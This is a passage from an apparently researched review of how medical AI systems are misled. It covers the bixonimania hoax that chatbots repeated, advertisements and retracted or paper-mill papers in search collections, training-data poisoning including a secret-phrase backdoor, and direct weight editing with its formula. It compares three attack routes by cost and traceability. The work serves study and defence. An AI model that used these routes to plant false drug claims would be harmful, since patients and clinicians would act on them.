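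Better records would settle most of this. If the team had saved the links that each chatbot displayed, or the companies released their search logs, anyone could see which pages the model had retrieved. Another test would be to ask the same version of the model the same question with search switched off. If it still named the disease, the word would have to be in its training data. It would also help to test a control name made up in the same style but never published. A chatbot that also described the control disease as "relatively rare" would be making up its answer rather than repeating something it had found.

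The right remedy depends on whether the early answers came from live search or from training. Kumar recommends retrieval-augmented generation as one way to make medical chatbots more accurate. If the answers came from live search, the invented disease got in through retrieval, and more retrieval would not have helped. Kumar's other suggestion, filtering out suspicious sources, would have been more useful. Falsehoods that enter through training are a separate problem because they stay in the model after the web page is gone.

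### Easy to plant, hard to come across

An invented word lets an attacker meet both conditions for a successful attack with almost no effort. When a user asks about bixonimania by name, only the planted pages contain the word, so any search that gives weight to rare words will put them first. Nothing in the search results or the model's memory then contradicts them. The attacker doesn't need to guess how people will phrase the question or optimise the text for a retriever.

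Correct texts about a common drug can push a false claim out of the search results, as they did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. For two years, there were no correct texts about bixonimania to do this. Velmorax, with only a label and two trials, would be closer to bixonimania than to aspirin, because few correct texts could displace a false claim about it.

But few people ask about a disease they have never heard of. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, which have a vast genuine literature. She told Scientific American that they suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. The genuine literature therefore gave ordinary patients some protection, and someone who asked only about red eyelids would probably have received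 sensible advice.

An attacker who wanted to do harm would therefore need to get people to look up the disease's name, for instance through advertisements or social media posts. A chatbot would then confirm what they had read. This combination seems more dangerous than the fake papers alone, and a seller wouldn't need to persuade anyone that doctors are wrong about how a well-known drug works.

Press accounts of the case quote individual answers without reporting how many times the team asked, so there is no attack success rate to compare with the laboratory results. The chatbots also gave inconsistent answers. La Nación (2026) reports that by 2026 Copilot described bixonimania as not yet a widely recognised diagnosis and Perplexity called it an "emerging term". The newspaper interprets these answers as growing scepticism, but a reader could easily take "not yet widely recognised" to mean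 that the disease is real and new.

Nobody can repeat the experiment with the word "bixonimania", because articles about the hoax now outnumber the original pages. For the same reason, the chatbots' later answers about bixonimania don't show that they have become better at spotting fakes. A fair test would need a new invented disease that no journalist had written about.

### Was it worth the risk?

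Osmanovic Thunström says the team talked to physicians and patients to limit the harm. She also consulted an ethics adviser and, according to ThePrint, chose a condition that was not life-threatening. The ridiculous name was meant to safeguard medical staff. These precautions were sensible, and experiments on private copies of a corpus can't show what happens on the live web.

The text could do more harm than the choice of disease suggests. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* claims that doctors often confuse the condition with conjunctivitis and that most patients recover after wearing blue-light glasses for two weeks. A person with an infected eye who got that advice from a chatbot might wait two weeks before seeing a doctor. There is no mention of this happening in any of the accounts, but it became more likely the longer the papers stayed online.

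Leaving the preprints up until 2026 is the hardest part to defend, because the team had its main result by the end of April 2024, when several chatbots had already repeated claims about the disease. The delay produced a second finding, the citation in Cureus, but it also left the fake papers where patients and researchers could find them and contributed to the retraction of an article based on 250 real patients. That article's authors and reviewers bear much of the blame, since the fake paper it cited has "r-BS design" in its title and made-up participants in its methods.

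Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made the disease look more credible to language models, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but nobody compared the chatbots' answers before and after the article appeared. The citation shows that one careless sentence can carry an unreviewed claim into a peer-reviewed article, which a filter based on publication type would let through.

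The companies defended their products without explaining how the disease had got into their chatbots' answers. La Nación reports that a Google spokesperson said the company had always been open about the limits of generative AI and that Gemini advises users to consult professionals on medical matters. Gemini did recommend an ophthalmologist when it described bixonimania. That advice could limit the harm, because an eye doctor would probably find the real cause, but it also sends people to a clinic about a disease that doesn't exist. Tangermann quotes OpenAI as saying that its technology had become "better at providing safe, accurate medical information". ChatGPT's reversal in March 2026 makes this less reassuring, since it had first identified the disease as probably made up and then called it real.

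Doctors who commented on the case mostly directed their criticism elsewhere. Pablo Young of the British Hospital in Buenos Aires told La Nación that AI inventing things is less of a problem than a system that fails to verify them. This is largely right for bixonimania, since the chatbots did not invent the disease, and the preprint server, the authors in India and the reviewers at Cureus each had a chance to stop it before Nature did.

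### Advertisements and slanted truth

Osmanovic Thunström had nothing to sell, but a maker of blue-light glasses could have written much the same papers for profit. Most commercial text about medicine is less crude. It promotes a product with statements that are true, or at least defensible, and omits those that would deter buyers.

An advertisement can change which drug a model chooses, even when it is labelled as an advertisement. In a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases, adding a labelled advertisement for a drug raised the share of answers that chose that drug from 35% to 47.6%.

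The rise of 12.6 percentage points is smaller than the 16 to 51 points that a false medical claim produced in Linzmayer and Elhadad's exam questions, although the models and tasks differed. It also doesn't measure how often the models made medical errors. They chose the drug in about a third of cases without any advertisement, so it was presumably a reasonable option for some patients. Switching from one suitable drug to another might cost more without doing harm. A switch would be more serious if the advertised drug had worse side effects or was wrong for the patient.

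The result applies only when the model reads the advertisement. It doesn't cover advertisements that a website shows next to a finished answer, although these may still influence the doctor. This distinction is hard to maintain in a system that searches the open web, where a manufacturer's page may mix product information and promotion in the same passage.

A private stem cell clinic, for example, has an interest in what such pages contain. Suppose its website accurately describes an early trial, the clinic's equipment and three satisfied patients, but doesn't mention that larger trials found no benefit. Each sentence is true, yet a patient who asks a chatbot about the treatment could wrongly conclude that it works.

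False claims and selective reporting of true ones need different checks. If a document wrongly gives velmorax's dose limit as 40 mg, someone can compare it with the label and remove it. If velmorax's maker publishes ten accurate pages about its successful trial and none about the failed one, there is no false sentence to remove. The remedy is to find the failed trial and include it in what the model reads. For a new drug, though, the maker's pages could take all five places in the search results, leaving no room for the failed trial.

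Accurate text can badly mislead a model, as the selective passages did in the study by Manczak and colleagues. The two cases also differ in intent, since publicising a company's best results is marketing, which is often legal, while inventing a trial is fraud. The model receives only the text, so it can't identify the motive behind a page, and taking the wrong drug can harm a patient just as much when the page is accurate.

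## Retracted, paper-mill and predatory publications

Biomedical collections also contain papers that are unreliable but were not written to mislead a search system. Some have been retracted, or formally withdrawn by the journal, because of fraud, a serious error or a breach of the journal's rules, though publishers usually leave the text online with a warning. Others come from paper mills, businesses that produce fake or worthless papers and sell places on the author list, or from predatory journals, which charge authors a fee and publish their work with little or no real peer review. A retriever ranks these papers by their words, as it does sound research.

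### How many there are

*Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (Baas, 2025) reports that the best-known database of retractions, which the news site Retraction Watch maintains, held 55,237 items in August 2024, not all of them retractions. *The landscape of biomedical research* reports that PubMed had 13,569 papers marked as retracted in April 2023, and that five months later the Retraction Watch database listed 18,786 papers that PubMed indexes. Many of the roughly 5,000 additional papers may have been retracted between the two counts rather than missed by PubMed, because the publisher Hindawi retracted about 8,000 paper-mill articles that year.

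Paper-mill articles are harder to count because their buyers want them to pass for real research. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 1.5% to 2% of all papers published in 2022 closely resemble paper-mill or retracted articles.

Journals can take years to retract such papers. The citation index Web of Science put the journal *Bioengineered* on hold in 2024 and dropped it in May 2025. In October 2026 the journal retracted another 119 papers during an investigation into suspected paper-mill activity, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). Before then, a check for retractions would not have flagged any of these 119 papers.

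There is no agreed count of predatory journals, partly because people disagree about how to distinguish weak journals from dishonest ones. As a rough indication of scale, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) says that 20,000 journals advertise dubious "impact factors", which are supposed to show how often researchers cite a journal. Some of those journals may be honest in other ways.

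### References to papers that don't exist

Papers can also cite studies that don't exist. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked nearly 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers for invented references. They found such references in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Practical Neurology notes that the audit covered only references with PubMed identifiers and didn't estimate how many fabrications it missed, so the true rates could be higher. The audit also couldn't distinguish paper-mill fabrications from those caused by careless use of AI.

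Careless use can be innocent. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a PNAS commentary on the aging brain whose authors had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed numbers into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references it produced did not exist. The authors hadn't checked them, and PNAS retracted the article nine months after publishing it.

A retriever can find a sentence that cites an invented reference, even though the cited paper doesn't exist, and a model may repeat that sentence as an established finding. The sentence might still be true. Topaz told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that such references will end up in clinical guidelines, though the audit didn't trace any into one. He also said that nobody had corrected or retracted any of those his team identified.

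### How a retraction notice gets lost

Suppose a journal retracts one of the two trials of velmorax because the researchers invented some of the patients. A doctor who asks an AI system about the drug will learn of the retraction only if the notice stays attached to the trial's text from the journal to the answer.

When a trial is retracted, PubMed gives the retraction notice a separate record with its own number, and the trial's abstract usually stays unchanged. Of 11,998 papers that PubMed marked as retracted, only 242 had a word such as "retracted" or "withdrawn" in the abstract, according to *The landscape of biomedical research*. PubMed also labels the original record, but a system that copies only the abstracts loses that label. An unchanged abstract keeps the same embedding, so it ranks as high as before.

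Old copies cause a similar problem. A system that downloaded PubMed in January has no record of a retraction in March unless someone updates it. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* traces one example, a study of the cancer drug tamoxifen that its journal retracted in May 2025. PubMed and the publisher both displayed clear warnings, but the research tool SciSpace offered what appeared to be the original PDF without one. When the hospital librarians asked SciSpace's chat function about a retraction, it replied that the paper did not discuss one. Authors also post copies on preprint servers and personal websites, where the journal can't add a warning.

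Cutting papers into passages removes still more warnings. If the word "retracted" appears only in the title, a passage from the results section won't contain it. A stamp on every page should survive better, but the model may still not mention it. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, uploaded a visibly stamped paper to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM, and none of them gave a warning when summarising it (*How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*).

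A system may even have the correct label and leave it out of the answer, as Tay found with two AI research assistants, scite and Primo. A third, Undermind, warned about a paper whose title in its records included "RETRACTED", but not about another whose title lacked the word. Ai2 Scholar QA explained the retraction of a much-discussed paper, probably because other articles had mentioned it, but summarised an obscure retracted paper as if it were sound. A retracted trial of a new drug would probably be more like the obscure paper. Tay tested only two papers, so the results show how warnings can be lost but not how often this happens.

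### Tests of tools that can search

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. Between June and September 2025, they tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles: the ten most cited and five of the most recent. For each article, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant papers and a summary of the article, and asked whether and why it had been retracted. They asked each question twice.

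| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 articles) | Cited in a topic overview without a warning (of 15) | Rating changed on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9% |

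The three tools built for research did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several such tools rely on databases that are not regularly synchronised with PubMed. OpenEvidence, which they analysed separately, did well on topic overviews but poorly at identifying retracted articles.

The first column is a strict test, because one vague answer out of five fails the whole set, and the raters marked "heavily criticized" as wrong. The second is lenient, because a tool also passed if it didn't find the article. The researchers asked about retraction only for retracted papers, so a tool that called every paper retracted would have got that question right every time.

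A smaller test suggests that better retraction data helps. *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes how reporters asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted medical-imaging papers in June 2025. Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in August it cited only 5. The drop is large, though other parts of the product may also have changed in those two months.

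All of these products have changed since, but the problem remains. In October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for a trustworthy article on how the protein TIGIT regulates the immune system (*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, 2026). It recommended a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation", although the journal had retracted that paper in July 2024 for falsified data. This is one answer to one question, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT recommends retracted papers.

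### What models remember without searching

Models that can't search have to rely on their training, and their results are worse. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three offline models on the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed articles. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B described 82% of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%. When a model correctly identified a retraction, its explanation was often wrong.

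The prompt may have led the models to identify fewer retractions than they could have, because it instructed them to answer from the title and abstract. They often replied, correctly, that the supplied text didn't mention a retraction. In about 49,000 usable answers on the full text of sound articles, the models wrongly claimed a retraction only 55 times.

That collection of sound articles accidentally included three whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", and the models recognised them as retracted in eight of nine attempts. Nine attempts is a small sample, but the contrast with the 161 articles is striking. Including the label in the text that the model reads may work better than relying on the model to recall it.

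Two other studies are harder to interpret because it isn't clear whether the chatbots searched the web. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, wrote one question for each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted articles, and DeepSeek-V3 based only one. The study gives Grok 3's count as 53 in one sentence but 69 in its table. The correct figure must be 69, since Grok and ChatGPT had 59 of these articles in common, which is more than 53.

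Every question behind these numbers took the form "Which study concludes that...", followed by the retracted paper's own conclusion, so the correct answer was the retracted paper, ideally with a warning. ChatGPT gave a warning in 46 or 47 of its 74 answers (the study reports both) and Grok in 32 of 69. DeepSeek used a retracted article only once, but this does not indicate caution, because it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

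Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that Konradin Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots on a list of 132 anaesthesia references: 50 retracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt, 50 of his sound papers, and 32 papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers but only about 4.5% of the other authors' work, which suggests that the author's reputation partly influenced their answers.

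### The experiment that is missing

These tests check whether a tool cites a retracted paper or recognises that it was retracted. Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment that adds retracted or paper-mill articles to a biomedical RAG corpus, or removes them, and measures how the medical answers change. Consensus's before-and-after result comes closest, but the reporters counted citations and didn't check whether the advice improved.

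It is therefore unknown how often a retracted paper makes an answer wrong. The risk is probably greatest for a new drug such as velmorax, where a retracted trial is half the trial evidence. Paper-mill articles could also fill the top five results, because a mill might sell many similar papers on one subject.

Models probably won't discount weak studies without being told to. The 24 models tested in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) showed no scepticism towards studies with design flaws, unlike the human experts whose reviews served as the standard. These studies were flawed but not necessarily fake, so the result is only a guide to how models would treat fake ones.

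A proper experiment would run the same questions on four versions of a corpus: one with the retracted papers unmarked, one with them labelled, one without them, and one with a similar number of sound papers removed. The fourth is needed because deleting any papers can change what the retriever finds. Clinicians could then compare the answers without knowing which version produced them. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) proposes "retraction-aware" measures for evaluating AI systems that do research. These would be useful, but a system that cites no retracted papers could still give advice based on them if it relies on a review article that included them.

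### Checking for retractions at query time

The most direct remedy is to check each retrieved passage against a current list of retractions before it reaches the model. The lookup needs only the passage's DOI, the permanent identifier that most journal articles have. Tay notes that the Retraction Watch data is now free to download and recommends leaving out retracted papers by default. If a user needs one, ordinary code should mark it as retracted in the answer, so that the warning doesn't depend on the model. The stamped PDFs support this approach, because the models received the warning and didn't pass it on.

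Leaving out retracted papers can keep readers from learning about the retractions. A doctor who has heard of the retracted velmorax trial and asks about it may still believe it if the answer mentions only the other trial. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools exclude or clearly flag retracted papers, and that general chatbots label them, since people may ask chatbots about a famous retraction for historical reasons.

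The list is incomplete. Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, told MIT Technology Review that a comprehensive database would take more resources than anyone has, because people have to do the work by hand. Publishers also use different labels for similar problems, and some remove papers without announcing it, which *Predicting retracted research* calls "stealth" retractions. A copy on an author's website may have no DOI to look up.

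Even a perfect list of retractions would miss papers that journals haven't retracted yet. The article that cited bixonimania, for example, wasn't retracted for sixteen months. A predatory journal may never retract anything. Checking against the list also misses papers that look sound but repeat a retracted result. Of the 529 citations to the TIGIT paper, 469 came before its retraction, and many of those citing papers presumably remain in good standing.

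### Predicting which papers will be retracted

A classifier could in principle catch bad papers earlier. Pub-Guard-LLM is a small language model that Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues trained on 10,000 PubMed articles, about a quarter of them retracted. It takes an article's title, abstract, authors, institutions and journal, along with ratings of how prominent each of these is, then predicts whether the article is at risk of retraction and explains why. The researchers generated the training explanations by telling a larger model to argue for the known outcome, so Pub-Guard-LLM's own explanations may sound convincing even when its prediction is wrong.

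The model had an average F1 score of 76.2% on five test sets, and the strongest comparison model scored 66.9%. F1 combines the share of bad papers that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

Between 22% and 39% of the articles in those test sets were retracted, far more than in a normal collection, where a larger share of the classifier's warnings would be false. Suppose that when 30% of the papers are bad, the classifier catches 76% of the bad papers, and 76% of the papers it flags are bad. It then wrongly flags about 10% of the sound papers. At the same rates, in a collection of 10,000 papers of which 2% are bad, it would catch 152 of the 200 bad papers but also flag about 1,000 sound ones, so about seven in eight of its warnings would be false.

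The classifier also relies heavily on reputation. Without the prominence ratings, its score fell to 66.5%, about level with the comparison model. When the researchers compared its predictions for articles on similar subjects, they found signs of bias against low-ranked journals for 46% of the articles. Having the model weigh arguments for and against each article reduced the total number of bias cases across all types of metadata by about 30% and lowered the F1 score only to 73.5%. Giving it related sound papers for comparison reduced bias cases by 81.5% but lowered the score to 49.9%.

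A filter like this could remove an honest case report about a rare disease because it came from an unknown hospital and a minor journal, and keep a fraudulent paper by a famous professor. It was also trained on data in which undiscovered frauds are labelled as sound papers. Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues designed it to help editors before peer review and warn against using it to reject manuscripts automatically. Silently dropping papers from a medical corpus would be much the same mistake, and even harder to notice.

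### Whether "poison" is the right word

Targeted poisoning requires an attacker to choose a question and a wrong answer to it. Paper-mill publications don't fit this definition, because their buyers usually want a publication for a job application and aren't trying to influence what a chatbot tells patients. An honest researcher who retracts a paper after finding a mistake is even less like an attacker.

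Many retractions don't involve fraud. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) used language models to sort 16,663 retraction notices by reason and identified 1,540 papers, about 9%, that journals had withdrawn for fraud. The rest included honest errors, plagiarism, authorship disputes, publishers' mistakes and unclear cases. Honest errors can also make a result wrong, so the 9% isn't the share of retracted papers with false findings. A plagiarised report may be accurate, but it can make one trial look like two.

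One of the ten most cited papers in the test by Labenbacher and colleagues is a large trial of the Mediterranean diet. Its authors retracted it in 2018 over problems with how they assigned people to diets, then republished it in the same journal with a new analysis. The result was similar, so a system that treated the trial as poison would draw the wrong conclusion about the diet.

As with slanted marketing, though, the author's motive doesn't affect the model. An attacker who wanted a false dose of velmorax in PubMed could even pay a paper mill to write the paper.

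Motive matters for the defence because a paper mill has little reason to adapt to a hospital's search filter. A list of known bad papers therefore keeps working against the mill's old papers, whereas an attacker can write a new document that is on no list. A hospital that finds a retracted trial behind its advice on velmorax should correct the advice and look for patients who were treated based on it. It also needs to look for whoever planted the paper, but only if the paper appears to have been planted.

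## Poisoning the training data instead of the search collection

A fraudulent paper can mislead a RAG system only while it stays in the corpus, but a model trained on it may keep repeating its claim after the journal has removed the paper. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch and found that replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation was enough to make harmful answers more common.

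### Replacing text in The Pile

The team searched The Pile, a public collection of training text from 22 sources, for exact matches to 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that they found more than 14 million mentions, in about 4.5% of all documents. Names of individual drugs were among the rarest terms.

They then sorted the 22 sources by whether anyone reviews the text, and classed seven as vulnerable, including web pages from Common Crawl, files on GitHub and video subtitles. These seven supplied 27.4% of the medical concepts, according to the market-intelligence company Amplyfi. That probably understates the exposure, because the team counted Wikipedia and PubMed as stable. Newer collections also rely more on the open web. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in one recent collection and all of those in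 two others (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*).

GPT-3.5 wrote the false articles, 5,000 on each of ten topics per field. During training, the software swapped in text from these articles at random until that text made up 0.5% or 1% of all tokens. (Alber and colleagues' supplement shows that these rates are shares of the whole, although TechSpot describes them as shares of the text on the chosen topics.) The team trained six poisoned models this way and one clean model for comparison, each with 1.3 billion parameters and 31.4 billion training tokens. The 50,000 articles for one field contain only about 30 million tokens, so each article must have appeared five to ten times on average in a poisoned model's training.

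The team tested the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, using vaccine misinformation and a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 100 billion tokens. That rate amounted to one million poisoned tokens, or 2,000 articles.

The team poisoned only models it had trained itself. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the senior researcher works, misleadingly describes the team as injecting misinformation into models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

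### Harmful answers and unchanged exam scores

The researchers tested each model by giving it a few opening words, such as a disease name followed by "treatment", and letting it continue. Clinical reviewers judged hundreds of these passages for potential harm without knowing which model had written them. At the two higher rates, the poisoned models wrote more harmful text about the chosen topics and also about medical subjects that the false articles didn't cover. This attack was less precise than targeted poisoning of a search collection, where a planted document affects only the questions that retrieve it.

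Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the paper as reporting "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content" at the lowest poisoning rate. The quote doesn't specify whether the increase is relative or in percentage points, but percentage points are much more likely because the team found the increase statistically significant. A relative increase would turn 10 harmful answers in 100 into about 10.5, a change too small to detect by reading hundreds of passages. TechSpot's figure of over 7% for the same poisoning rate is the share of answers that contained false information, not the increase.

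The poisoned models did about as well as the clean one on five standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. But small, untuned models like these probably score little better than guessing on medical exams, so their scores had little room to fall. The result is weaker evidence about models that pass such exams easily.

The 2,000 vaccine articles cost $5 to generate. The team estimated that a similar attack on the largest LLaMA 2 model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. These figures cover only generating the articles, and the attacker would also have to get them onto the web and past the developer's filters.

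Graf and colleagues estimated how hard that is for comments posted on other people's websites. They simulated the posting on pages from Common Crawl. Only 3.4% of the pages had comments, text extraction kept 72% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those got through the filters of one recent training collection. Overall, about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. At that rate, getting 40,000 comments into the data would take about 31 million attempts, or about a million if the attacker used only pages with comments. The comments averaged 38 words, so they would also contain far less text than Alber and colleagues' articles.

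### The number of false documents or their share

The LLaMA 2 estimate assumes that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data, so larger training sets need more false articles. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise for a different attack. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish whenever a secret phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

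A secret phrase has no competition, though, because no genuine text teaches the model to respond to it differently. A false claim about a vaccine has to compete with a great deal of true text. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, found that for medical claims the share matters more. They took 12 disputed claims, estimated how many documents in three training collections supported or opposed each, and asked models about them. These are four of the claims in one collection, Dolma:

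| Claim | Estimated supporting documents | Share of documents taking a side that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets help arthritis | 330 | 66% |
| Fluoride in water raises cancer risk | 5,000 | 61% |
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 | 31% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 330 | 4% |

The first and last claims have the same number of supporting documents. When the researchers asked directly whether there was evidence for microchips in vaccines, every general model said there was none. None of the three models with public training data denied the claims about magnets or fluoride. This is only a correlation across 12 claims, and a claim with more support online may also be harder to refute.

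In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the share of false statements in the training data. They further trained existing models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 subjects, mostly well-known facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models favoured the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. The rate was 27% to 33% when 50% were false, and above 55% when at least 90% were false. The largest model reached the highest rate, about 64%.

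An attacker may therefore need both a minimum number of documents and a large share of the training data on the subject. For velmorax, a few hundred false web pages could easily outnumber the true ones, so the attacker would only need to reach the minimum number.

### From small models to current chatbots

Alber and colleagues tested base models, which only continue a text. Developers turn base models into chatbots through instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to answer requests. Graf and colleagues measured how instruction tuning changes the effect of poisoned training data. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, for example Pfizer over Moderna, and tested which company the models' output favoured.

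Poisoning biased larger models more, but instruction tuning also removed more of that bias. With 0.001% of tokens poisoned, the largest base model preferred the favoured company 11.2 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Instruction tuning reduced this gap to 2.3 points. In the smallest model, it reduced the gap only from 3.0 points to 1.8.

This is reassuring about chatbots, but a mild preference between two companies may be easier to remove than a medical falsehood. Instruction tuning also can't remove poison introduced after it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models, including instruction-tuned ones of up to 48 billion parameters, on false statements about capital cities. With 1,000 statements per fact, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. A hospital that trains a local model on its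 own documents could introduce errors this way.

In the same study, the false statements had less effect on decisions. In a guessing game that relied on the models' yes-or-no answers, choices of the false capital rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Asking a model about a fact therefore doesn't reliably show how it will use that fact.

Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model, at least within the range these studies cover. But none of them poisoned the original training data of a model nearly as large as today's leading ones, which also get different filtering and much more tuning. Alber and colleagues' figures of 0.001% and 4.8 points are best read as results for their own models.

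### Editing a finished model

An attacker with a copy of a model can edit it directly instead of poisoning its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false biomedical facts by changing about 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

The method treats part of one layer as a lookup table. A matrix W turns a pattern k, which represents a subject such as a drug, into a pattern Wk, which represents what the model associates with it. The attacker calculates a new pattern v′ that makes the false statement likely, then adds this to W:

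ΔW = (v′ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C describes how the patterns for other text are spread. Multiplying ΔW by k gives v′ − Wk, so the edited matrix turns k into v′. For another drug with pattern m, the change in the matrix's output is proportional to (C⁻¹k)ᵀm, which is close to zero if the two patterns have little in common. The edit can therefore change one fact and leave most others unchanged.

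Han and colleagues tried to edit 1,025 false facts into four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. The edited models also repeated the false facts in answer to reworded questions, and their perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same. Editing was more precise than training the models on the false statements.

They also edited false statements related to US medical exam questions into Llama 3 8B, and 36.0% of its answers changed. This figure counts any changed answer, whether or not it was the one the attacker wanted, so it isn't an attack success rate. Their finding that the false facts "persist over time" covers only a single conversation, in which they asked about a fact at the start and end, with unrelated questions in between. An edit to the weights would naturally last that long.

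### One false interaction by three routes

Suppose patients can safely take velmorax with tersadol, an invented migraine drug. The maker of a rival drug wants AI systems to warn that the combination causes internal bleeding.

To poison retrieval, an attacker gets one abstract with a false warning about two drugs into a hospital's search collection. Once the system has indexed the abstract, a doctor who asks about the drugs may see the warning, probably with a citation. A pharmacist who becomes suspicious can follow the citation to the abstract, and the hospital can delete it.

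To poison the training data, the company publishes hundreds of false web pages. A crawler collects some of them, a developer's filters remove most of those, and the developer releases a new model months later. Every product built on that model now warns about the combination without citing a source. By then the company may have taken its pages down, and it is hard to tell whether the warning came from those pages or was a hallucination.

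In the third route, the company edits an open medical model and uploads it to a public repository under a trustworthy name. A hospital that installs this copy gets the false warning from the first day.

| | Planted document in the corpus | False text in training data | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Something the system will index | Web pages that developers collect | A copy of the model and a way to distribute it |
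| False text needed | One to five documents per question in most experiments | 2,000 articles in the smallest test by Alber and colleagues | One statement per fact |
| Delay | Until the next index update | Until a developer trains and releases a model, often months | Until someone installs the copy |
| Systems reached | Those that search this corpus | All products built on the model, possibly from several developers | Those that use the copy or a model built from it |
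| Persistence | Until someone removes the document and its copies | Can outlast the web pages and further training | Until someone replaces the model |
| Tracing the source | Often possible through the citation | Very difficult | A file check reveals the change but not who made it |
| Repair | Delete the document and rebuild the index | Retrain or replace the model | Reinstall the original |

The file check compares hashes, short codes that are calculated from a file and change if the file does. Han and colleagues recommend it, but it works only if the hospital has the hash of a trusted original. It would not detect poisoned training data, because the official file is already poisoned.

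Abtahi and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoned medical AI, and that one compromised supplier could affect dozens to hundreds of institutions. These figures come from hypothetical scenarios, not from recorded attacks.

Poisoning the training data can reach the most people, but it gives the attacker little control over the result. Someone who wants a particular false answer in a particular hospital would do better to plant a document in its search collection. One false web page can also end up in both training data and a search collection, as the bixonimania posts may have done.

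### Repairing a corrupted model

Further training doesn't always undo the poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger-phrase attack. But in one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, further training on text that left out the affected countries increased false answers from 121 to 146 of 165 prompts.

Training on the true facts did better on direct questions. In an experiment where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the right capital at least 96% of the time. But their accuracy in the guessing game was 10.8%, compared with 88.4% for clean models given the same extra training. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the corrected models kept most of their accuracy in the game. The 10.8% result comes from three runs of a small experiment, but it is a reason to test corrected models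 on more than the corrected fact.

Alber and colleagues tried three remedies, none of which significantly reduced harmful answers. They took the 4-billion-parameter model trained on data with 0.001% poison and instructed it to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harm. They also gave it retrieval, adding to each prompt the closest match from 23 million PubMed abstracts. For the third remedy, they fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers.

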